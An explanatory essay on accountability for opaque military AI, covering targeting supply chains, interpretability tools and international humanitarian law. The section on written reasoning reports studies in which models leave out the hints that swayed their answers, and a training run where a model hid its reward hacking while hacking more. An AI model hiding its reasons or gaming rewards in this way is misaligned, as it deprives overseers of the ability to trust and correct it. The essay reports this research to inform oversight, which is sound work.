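# Accountability for military AI systems that cannot be explained

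## Opaque AI in defence and the people who answer for it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance video, plan supply, suggest targets and guide weapons. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the soldiers who use them, and often the engineers who built them, cannot tell why a system produced a given output. This is a problem when force is used, because somebody has to answer for what happened, and that normally includes giving reasons.

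Governments have mostly held that people are accountable whatever an AI system does. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that binds all its staff, states that humans keep responsibility and accountability for the lawful and ethical use of AI, but also that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in terms a human would understand. Both statements can be true, but only if people are accountable for something besides how the system reached its decision.

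In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model to find military vehicles in drone video. A defence contractor builds the model into mapping software, a ministry buys the software, and an army unit gives it to its targeting team. The software draws a box round each suspected military vehicle and shows a score between 0 and 1 beside it. An operator looks at the box and decides whether to report the vehicle to a commander, who can order a strike. One afternoon the software draws a box round a farm tractor towing a load of pipes, with a score of 0.91, and the team wants to know why.

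### Why a neural network gives no reasons

If the contractor had written the detector by hand, the program might contain a rule such as "mark any object longer than six metres with a hot engine". An engineer puzzled by the tractor could step through the program and find that rule. Military software can run to millions of lines, too many for one person to remember, but somebody wrote each line for a purpose, and another person with enough time can usually work out what it was.

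A neural network has no such lines to read, only a long chain of arithmetic. A video frame enters as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score. Nobody chooses the weights, which start out more or less random. A training program runs the network on thousands of frames in which people have already labelled the vehicles, measures how far each score is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the scores are mostly right. The engineers then have a file of perhaps tens of millions of numbers, with no indication of which ones bear on turrets, tracks or shadows.

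The system is opaque even though no information is missing. The engineers could print every multiplication that led from the tractor to 0.91, but this complete and correct record would not give them an explanation they could repeat to a board of inquiry. Perhaps the pipes resemble a gun barrel, or perhaps the military vehicles in the training footage mostly stood near trees, as the tractor did. Engineers cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone.

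AI systems that follow hand-written rules are generally transparent, and so are some small trained models. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) treats the difference between transparent and opaque systems as a matter of degree, with inspection by experts ceasing to be feasible as models grow more complex. Public bodies still buy opaque systems because they perform better on messy material, such as images and drone video, where simpler models struggle.

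How opaque a system is depends partly on who is trying to understand it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it but its current user cannot. The user may lack the training, the network may have too many connections for anyone to work through, or the developer may retrain it every few weeks, making each version obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developer, is in a position to understand it. The causes they list include mathematics that nobody has yet worked out, layers whose connection to the task people cannot identify, and programs that rewrite themselves during operation. They conclude that virtually all systems trained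 on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

The line is less sharp than the wording suggests. "Not yet worked out" describes the present state of mathematics, which changes. To argue that trained networks are opaque in principle, Wood and Rebera rely on the fact that no human oversaw how the weights formed or can separate what came from human instruction from what came from the data. That shows how little engineers know about a network's history, but not that nobody could ever understand the network. In a second paper, Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes the more guarded claim that many existing systems "may never be capable of being transparent".

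The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If the targeting team cannot understand the score but the company's engineers can, the ministry can pay for training, documents or an engineer on call. If the engineers cannot understand it either, the ministry has to decide whether to field a system that nobody can explain. The tools meant to explain such systems also have flaws.

### Explainable, predictable, reliable

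Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a true and understandable reason for a particular output. A heat sensor that marks everything above 60 °C is about as explainable as a device can be, because anyone can say why it marked something. It is still a poor way to find trucks, because it also marks bonfires.

Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee a system's behaviour, whether or not they can explain it. If the vehicle detector misses every truck parked under camouflage netting, a team that has noticed the pattern can foresee the failure and search under the nets itself, even if nobody knows what in the weights causes it.

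The Ministry of Defence defines reliability as behaviour that meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, and adds that outputs need not be entirely predictable. A detector that consistently finds 95 of every 100 military vehicles is reliable at that job even if nobody can predict which five it will miss.

People disagree about how much a soldier needs to understand about an AI system. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a widely held view that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in 2024 that a commander who knows when a system will work and when it will not knows enough to use it ethically and lawfully. Some officers hold similar views. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) cites an Israeli colonel who was sometimes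 "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", which meant following the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" does.

Wood has since added that testers can try an opaque system under many conditions and find it capable and reliable, and that people trust one another without knowing what goes on in each other's minds. The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, since a colleague can be asked for reasons and made to face the consequences of bad ones. Wood's position also rests on predictability, yet Wood grants that users can never have complete confidence in how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment. Predictability may well be enough for a commander using the system but too little for anyone investigating its use afterwards. Marijan objects that investigators looking into a possible war crime need some explainability to establish whether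 the system malfunctioned or a person made the wrong choice.

Reliability has another kind of limit, because a system is reliable only at particular tasks. Wood describes a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of nearby civilians. Even perfect accuracy at finding vehicles does not establish that striking them is permissible. Reliability is also tied to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which engineers designed and tested the system to work. The Ministry of Defence warns its staff not to expect reliable behaviour outside that domain or error-free behaviour inside it.

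### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use these words interchangeably. The UK guidance card *Responsibility vs Accountability, what is the difference?* defines *responsibility* as the tasks and duties that a person or group has to perform, which several people can share. Assigning responsibility settles beforehand who does what. The company's staff are responsible for labelling the training footage correctly, and the operator is responsible for checking each box.

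*Accountability* is the duty to answer to someone else for a decision or an outcome. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior officer, a court or a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The purpose is to let someone other than the decision-maker find out what happened and correct it.

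*Liability* is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to face punishment or pay compensation for harm, and it serves to deter, punish and compensate for some of the loss. An officer can be accountable for a poor decision, and lose a command over it, without being liable.

Bovens's definition requires actors to explain their own conduct. The official who approved the vehicle detector cannot explain the 0.91 score, but can explain which test results looked good enough, why the approval covered farmland, and what checks the operators had orders to make. A forum can judge all of this without knowing how the network produced the score. The approach works less well lower in the chain of command. If the operator passed the tractor to the commander solely because of the score, the operator can offer no further explanation, and the forum can only ask whether relying on the score was reasonable.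 Some philosophers argue that such cases create a responsibility gap, in which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

### From the model company to the operator

The *developer* is the company or agency that builds a model or the system around it, including the contractor that integrates the parts. The *deployer* is the ministry or armed service that acquires the system, approves it and issues it to units. The *operator* uses the system or acts on its output, under a commander who authorises the use.

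Real supply chains are less tidy than the invented case. The best-documented is that of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the contractor Palantir integrates the project's main software platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body, has produced computer-vision models, and the AI company Anthropic has supplied the language model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences, and in a March 2026 memo the deputy secretary of defense ordered that oversight of the platform be transferred to that office. Military commands and NATO allies use the platform, which puts a yellow box around possible targets in live drone or satellite video, much as in the invented case. The state is therefore both a developer and a deployer, and at least three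 organisations share the developer's role.

In the vehicle example, knowledge and control would typically fall out like this:

| Who | Can know | Can control | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company (developer) | Training footage, labels, its own test results | Weights, updates, licence terms | Where and how the unit uses the model |
| Integrating contractor (developer) | How model, video feed and screen fit together | Display, score threshold, record-keeping | How the company trained the model, unless a contract gives access |
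| Ministry (deployer) | Trial results, legal advice, intended uses | Purchase, approval, limits, withdrawal | Why a single output occurred |
| Commander | The mission, other intelligence, the rules for using force | Whether to use the system, whether to strike | Most of the detail behind the test results |
| Operator | The video itself, recent hits and misses | Whether to accept, query or reject a box | Why the box appeared |

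The person nearest the strike knows least about the model, and its developers may never learn that the strike happened. Buying a ready-made model widens this gap. An organisation that trains a model in-house for one task keeps control over the data, as *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* points out. A company might instead train its network on civilian photographs and later adapt it to drone video. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that systems built on models of civilian origin may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and obscure who is accountable.

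Those involved also assign responsibility differently. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story that LexisNexis carried in 2026. That places most of the responsibility on the last two rows of the table. The Ministry of Defence spreads responsibility more widely. It says that the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour, and that those who govern the system must identify a responsible person for each contributing factor, including the correctness of the training data. The Pentagon assumes in its principles that commanders will understand how their AI systems work. A contributor to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* calls that expectation unrealistic and asks whether it is fair to judge commanders by the traditional standards if they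 do not understand their systems.

Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the deployer. Before use, the state's lawyers carry out a weapons review to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. Somebody has to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place and working. The ministry also names an accountable officer, the official who answers for the system at a given stage of its life.

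How much the operator can do depends on the design. The vehicle detector described so far is a decision-support system, which means a person considers its output before acting. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque detector that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the error. They then put the same detector inside an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The same error now leads to an attack, possibly beyond radio range of anyone who could call it off. Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer properly checks the output, and it is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

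### What defence adds

Hospitals and banks also use opaque models, but an enemy has a reason to fool a military model, unlike a patient whose X-ray is being classified. Enemy troops who suspect that a detector misses trucks under netting will cover their trucks with it. They may also feed the model misleading inputs or tamper with its training data, and the Ministry of Defence requires its security analyses to cover both. The conditions of use also change, even when no one is trying to fool the system. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that has proved itself in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert, where its earlier results are a much weaker guide to how it will perform.

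Secrecy makes all of this hard to find out. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own personnel, from external transparency, towards other states and the public, and expects far more of the former. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published account of how a detector works would also show adversaries how to defeat it. But it keeps the evidence from most of the forums that might judge a decision.

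CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force, though people may have vetted many of the targets beforehand. In earlier exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says such systems can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but these figures measure pace and staffing, not how often the smaller cell was wrong.

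Mistakes at that pace can kill people before anyone corrects them. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Nothing public suggests that the software was wrong about there being a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, which is what mattered here. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike was not public until the journalist Katrina Manson described it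 in a book seven years later.

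## Finding out how much of the opacity can be removed

The public did not know about Maven's part in the Barisha strike because the files were secret, and anyone with the authority to release them could have changed that. The tractor in the invented case is a harder problem, because even the company cannot tell why the tractor scored 0.91. A ministry that calls both cases a "black box" may pay for research into a model when it only needed to ask for a document, or train operators on a score that nobody understands.

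The first step is therefore to sort the opacity by cause. Jenna Burrell, whose work Wood and Rebera draw on, named three causes in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016): deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the way learned models compute. A system is usually opaque for all three reasons, so it is easier to sort individual questions about a system than whole systems. An assessor can collect the questions that operators, lawyers and investigators want answered, and put each one to an operator, then to an inspector with full access, and finally to the engineers who built the model. Who is first able to answer a question indicates which remedy is needed.

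Suppose an operator asks whether the training footage included farm machinery. The company knows but won't say, because it treats its dataset as a trade secret or because the footage came from a classified source. Contract terms and an inspector with the right clearance can remove this kind of opacity. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, suggest keeping such systems closed to the general market but open to audit by trusted government partners. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, so they write from a buyer's perspective. An inspection can also reveal that a supplier who calls the reasons for an output proprietary does not know them.

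The operator may also wonder whether 0.91 means a 91% chance of a military vehicle. The engineers can explain that it doesn't unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes, for instance by counting how many boxes scored around 0.9 contained a vehicle. An hour of training is enough to teach this, though the unit may need another hour whenever the company retrains the model.

The operator, the inspector and the engineers all fail to answer the team's original question of why the system drew a box around the tractor at all. This opacity lies in the model, and the remedies for it are much less certain.

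### Using a simpler model

The most direct remedy is to replace the opaque model with an interpretable one, whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objected to explaining opaque models afterwards because an explanation that matched the model's calculation in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

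Rudin calls it a myth, though one many engineers believe, that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that comes as a table of meaningful columns. In one of Rudin's examples, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and it draws on more than 100 factors. Much military data is also tabular. A model that forecasts when a truck will need a new gearbox, for example, works from mileage, age and service history, and a ministry should want a good reason before it accepts an opaque one. Some weapons use even simpler data. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that close-in systems that shoot down missiles rely mainly on speed and heading.

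Video is different, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues tried to build a readable image classifier. Their network compares patches of a new picture with stored patches from training pictures and adds up the similarity scores, so a user can see which patches it matched. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. But the comparison still takes place inside a neural network. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to see and got such a model to match a bird's stomach with a stored picture of a head. The display still correctly showed which patches the network had matched, but the match made no sense to a person.

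A ministry can measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose on drone video. It could ask the company to build the best readable detector it can, then run that detector and the opaque one on the same footage. If the opaque model finds 95 of 100 vehicles and the readable one finds 93, the ministry may well accept missing two more vehicles in exchange for having reasons for the detections. It probably will not if the readable model finds only 70.

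### Explaining the output afterwards

If the ministry keeps the opaque detector, the company can add a second program that produces an explanation for each output, often a heat map if the input is an image. In a common version, the program calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the sensitive areas red. If the pipes behind the tractor are red, the operator may conclude that the detector mistook them for a gun barrel.

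A heat map shows which areas of an image affected the score, but not what the network identified them as. Wood repeats Rudin's example of a network that analysed a photograph of a dog. One heat map showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and another the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps looked very similar. Anyone who had seen only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

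Some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroyed the network's ability to recognise anything, so a faithful heat map should have changed greatly. Maps from some methods did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed until the random weights reached the layers nearest the image, and seem to have traced edges in the picture. An assessor with a copy of the model can repeat this check on any heat-map tool a supplier offers.

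Feature scores assign a number to each part of the input. One common version, SHAP, uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program hides different combinations of parts of the frame and records the detector's score for each. A part's feature score is the average amount it adds to the detector's score, taken over every order in which the parts could be revealed. Suppose the detector scores the frame 0.10 with the pipes and the nearby trees hidden, 0.60 with only the pipes visible, 0.30 with only the trees visible, and 0.91 with both visible. The pipes add 0.50 if revealed first and 0.61 if revealed second, an average of 0.555. The trees add 0.20 if revealed first and 0.31 if revealed second, an average of 0.255. The two averages sum to 0.81, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.91.

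The arithmetic is sound, but it describes how the detector treats doctored frames, which may be unlike any it processes in use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier that sorted real defendants purely by race, but detected the artificial records that explanation programs generate and sorted those by an irrelevant column. LIME, a method related to SHAP, then mostly gave the irrelevant column as the reason. SHAP was harder to fool, though not immune. A supplier with something to hide could do the same, so assessors should use some tools that the supplier has not seen.

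Explanations of this sort were still fragile in 2025. Lindelauf and Meerveld report that even for object detection, explainability depends heavily on the model, its training data and the setting, and often gets worse when the data shifts. Explanations are therefore likely to fail in the same unfamiliar conditions where the detector fails. Wood adds that attaching explanations to a model can leave its workings just as opaque.

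### Studying the network itself

Researchers can also look for patterns in the network's internal activity. They might find one that appears whenever a wheel is in view, suppress it, and see whether the output changes as they expected. This test is an advantage over heat maps, because a wrong explanation will often predict the wrong change.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaches its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model activated an internal pattern for Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. But they found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of expert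 work.

An operator cannot wait hours for an explanation of one box, but the ministry's engineers could reasonably spend a week investigating the tractor case if the company gives them the model's weights. A vehicle detector is much smaller than a language model, which should make it easier to analyze, though the engineers might still find no explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked their model to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one.

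### Reading a model's written reasoning

The vehicle detector produces only a box and a score, so it has no reasoning to read. Platforms such as Maven now also include language models, many of which write out their working before they answer, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. The contractor could add a language model to the targeting software to write a sentence of justification beside each box, but a different network would have produced the score, so the sentence would comment on the picture without explaining how the detector scored it.

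Even when one model does the whole job, its written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the answer changed to match the hint, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so more detailed reasoning is not necessarily more truthful.

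Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those runs, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A military platform that shows operators the answer and discards the reasoning would lose most of this evidence.

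These percentages are less reliable than they look. When Young tried three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate varied by as much as 12.9 percentage points. The test also checks only whether the text mentions one planted clue, which is a small part of whether the text is true. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no planted clues and looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

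Training can make a model more opaque. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61% while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A ministry should ask whether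 its own suppliers apply such penalties.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which allows reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, nobody had observed this causing trouble with Astra in practice at the time. An assessor can best use written reasoning as a source of leads. Any bad reason it mentions is worth following up, but the model may also have had bad reasons that it left out.

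### Whether soldiers need explanations

None of these remedies can reliably give an operator a true and complete reason within seconds. Wood thinks this matters less than many people suppose. An autonomous weapon with no human supervisor has nobody to read its explanations while it is in use. Explanations prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target, so they would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. Where a person supervises the system, a brief explanation may omit the factor that caused the mistake, and a full one requires time and computing skills that soldiers in combat rarely have.

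Wood also worries that officers who are given explanations may assume that anyone who can read them can run the system, and cut back the long practice through which operators learn its quirks. In later work Wood compares the operator to a dog handler, who can often sense that the animal is about to misbehave without knowing why. Wood still sees value in explanations, but mainly for the engineers who design a system or find out what went wrong with it.

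Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that a defence organisation buying AI needs to understand what happens "under the hood" if it is to use AI safely, ethically and in line with its strategy. They distrust sales presentations and off-the-shelf products, and want armed forces to build up their own expertise at every level, even if that slows adoption. They leave open what kind of explanation a user or commander needs, and think that answering this takes military knowledge. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, goes further and proposes making explicability a legal requirement for autonomous weapons.

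The two positions are closer than they sound, because they concern different people. Wood's troubleshooters are much like the experts Lindelauf and Meerveld want the ministry to employ. Someone there has to judge whether the tractor case was a one-off or the first of many, and on either view an explanation would help. Wood's argument is stronger for an operator with thirty seconds to check a box, at least while heat maps are this unreliable. But a handler develops a feel for an animal through long acquaintance, and operators won't have that with the model if the company retrains it every few weeks. Both sides also argue from examples rather than trials with operators, so we can only guess how much explanations would make soldiers overconfident.

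### The written finding

The assessor should finish with a short written finding that states which opacity remains, for whom, and what the assessors tried. For the vehicle detector, it might look like this:

| Question | What the assessors tried | What remains, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training footage include farm machinery? | A cleared inspector examined the dataset | Nothing for the ministry, which now knows there were no tractors. Operators have a summary but cannot see the footage |
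| What does a score of 0.91 mean? | Engineers compared scores with outcomes, and operators took a one-hour course | Nothing, until the company retrains the model |
| Would a readable model do the job? | The company built one, which found 70 of 100 vehicles against 95 | The ministry still depends on the opaque model |
| Why did the tractor get a box? | Heat maps, feature scores and a week's study of the network | Nobody knows, including the company. With the pipes hidden, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.30 |

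The wording of the last row should keep observation separate from interpretation. Anyone with the model and the frame can repeat the test and observe that the score falls when the pipes disappear. The claim that the detector mistook the pipes for a gun barrel is an interpretation, and the finding should label it as one. The finding should also record the tools that failed their checks, so that nobody later presents one of their heat maps to a board of inquiry as the reason for a strike.

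A finding holds only for the model version and conditions the assessors examined. If the company retrains the detector, or the army moves it from farmland to a desert, the assessors will have to ask at least some of the questions again.

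## Judging whether an unexplainable system is lawful to use

The assessors' finding goes to the ministry's lawyers, who decide whether the army may use a detector that marked a tractor for reasons nobody knows. They work mainly from international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Kwik and Van Engers note in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) that this law contains no explicit ban on opaque AI, and they think a new treaty on the subject is unlikely soon. So the lawyers have to apply general rules that diplomats wrote with guns and bombs in mind.

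Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats its main rules on precautions in attack as customary law that binds every state.

### What the rules on attack require

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. This test applies to the target itself, however the army found it. Even a perfect explanation of the detector's score would not establish that the target is lawful, because "military vehicle" and "military objective" are different categories. A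 military ambulance is a military vehicle but has special protection, while a farm tractor hauling pipes to an enemy fuel depot may be a lawful target.

The Protocol also requires soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat the person as one. If they are unsure whether the enemy is using an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, they must presume the enemy is not using it. The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt triggers these rules, so no score from an AI system can settle by itself whether they apply.

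Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan rocket, which the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Engineers understood how the rocket worked, but the tribunal objected to where it might land. The same test can apply to an opaque system.

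Proportionality also concerns an attack's effects. Commanders must not launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. They have to forecast that harm, and an opaque system makes this harder only if they cannot foresee what it will do.

Article 57, on precautions, comes closest to requiring a reason for the system's output. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Verification requires evidence about the target, but an explanation of the score is only one possible source. The operator could also zoom in, wait for the vehicle to turn, or ask another drone crew to look. If the picture then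 clearly shows a tractor, the operator can call off the strike without knowing why the network produced 0.91.

### The argument that lawful targeting needs an explanation

Scott Sullivan, who teaches at the US Military Academy, takes a stricter view in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The argument has three premises:

1. The rules on attack call for human judgement. A commander has to decide honestly and reasonably, on the facts available, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is acceptable.
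2. A commander who relies on a system's output can make that judgement only by knowing what the output rests on.
3. Neural networks cannot supply this knowledge, because tracing their calculations would not produce an intelligible reason.

If all three are true, a commander who relies on such a system cannot make the judgement that the law requires.

Sullivan states the second premise cautiously, saying that an honest determination is "difficult" without knowing the basis of the output. That is enough to support his main demand, that governments give explainability more priority. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a core principle, but the revised strategy set no goals for it, and a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023 left it out. However, the premise would have to be true without exception to prove that using an opaque system is unlawful.

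Jensen disputes the first premise, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, argued similarly in 2019 that human control is a useful means of protecting civilians but not an end in itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules, disagrees. In a statement that Jensen quotes, it maintains that combatants must make the judgements themselves and that AI systems must be designed to let them do so. States have not settled this dispute, which matters most for autonomous weapons and less in the vehicle example, where a commander decides on every strike.

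The third premise is true of the tractor's score but too broad as a general claim. Hiding the pipes lowered the score, and a commander could use that fact without further explanation by ordering extra checks on vehicles with long loads.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what people can check for themselves. An operator can see a vehicle in the video, but not whether somebody belongs to an armed group. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes Israel's Lavender system, which combined data from many sources to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets for human analysts to examine. If the analysts have separate evidence about a person, they can verify the suggestion without knowing how Lavender produced it. If they have only the output, Sullivan is right that they need to know what it is based on.

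They also need time. Israeli officials said another system, the Gospel, had raised the number of targets the military could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. A team of the same size would have far less time to spend on each target, and might come to rely on the system's output alone.

Sullivan's case is also strong where a system weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge changes with the campaign, and Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. A commander who was told only that an attack was "proportionate" would not know how the system had valued the bridge or the people living beside it. It would be safer for the system to estimate casualties and the commander to weigh them against the military advantage. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that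 the use of AI is already "mechanizing" targeting law, including parts that its drafters left open to judgement.

### Reasonable belief and human intuition

Lawyers judge a commander by what it was reasonable to believe before the attack, not by how it turned out. Kwik and Van Engers write that humanitarian law does not penalise people for accidents, bad luck or mistaken but reasonable expectations if they acted rationally and in good faith. In return, commanders have to consider the relevant information, including what their weapons can and cannot do. For an AI system, Kwik and Van Engers think commanders need a reasonable understanding of how it will work in the situation at hand, but do not expect them to trace the algorithm while lives are at stake.

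They illustrate the point with an American Patriot air-defence battery that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A main cause was that the designers had not looked hard enough for the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either. An explanation of each output might have helped, but so would a warning about when the system was likely to fail.

Kwik and Van Engers still conclude that a state arguably cannot lawfully use a fully opaque weapon, one that offers no interpretability at all. Nobody could foresee its behaviour well enough to take precautions, or correct the fault after an accident. But they suggest that commanders may need to understand only how inputs affect outputs, which engineers can often establish even when they cannot explain a network's inner workings. They also write mainly about physical weapons, not software that advises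 a person.

The commander's reasons for a strike are separate from the network's. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that nobody currently expects an AI system to explain its reasoning, and that the aim is for people to be able to explain the decisions they base on the system. A commander might explain a strike by saying that the video showed a gun turret, that shells had come from the same field an hour earlier, and that the detector had worked well in similar terrain.

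Human judgement can be opaque too. People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, and soldiers often rely on intuition to judge whether an approaching civilian is a threat. If a soldier can lawfully act on intuition, a decision cannot be unlawful merely because it is opaque.

William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people can identify, understand and forgive a human error, and learn from it. When an AI system makes a mistake, he writes, they may take a long time to discover what went wrong, or never discover it.

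The comparison does not always favour the human, though. A board of inquiry can ask a sentry for reasons, but the answer may be mistaken, and the board cannot rerun the moment with one detail changed, as engineers can with the detector. But a sentry's bad habit affects only one post, while a fault in a model affects every unit using that version. The analogy with human intuition rebuts a blanket objection to opacity, but it is not evidence that a particular detector is good enough.

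### Boothby's questions

Boothby raised the comparison with humans as one of ten questions written after a US Cyber Command legal conference in 2026. The first is whether an AI process can count as discriminating under Article 51(4) if nobody can explain its outcome. Boothby restates the question for proportionality, but asks about outcomes that nobody can predict. The change matters because predicting an outcome is much closer to what the treaty requires than explaining it is.

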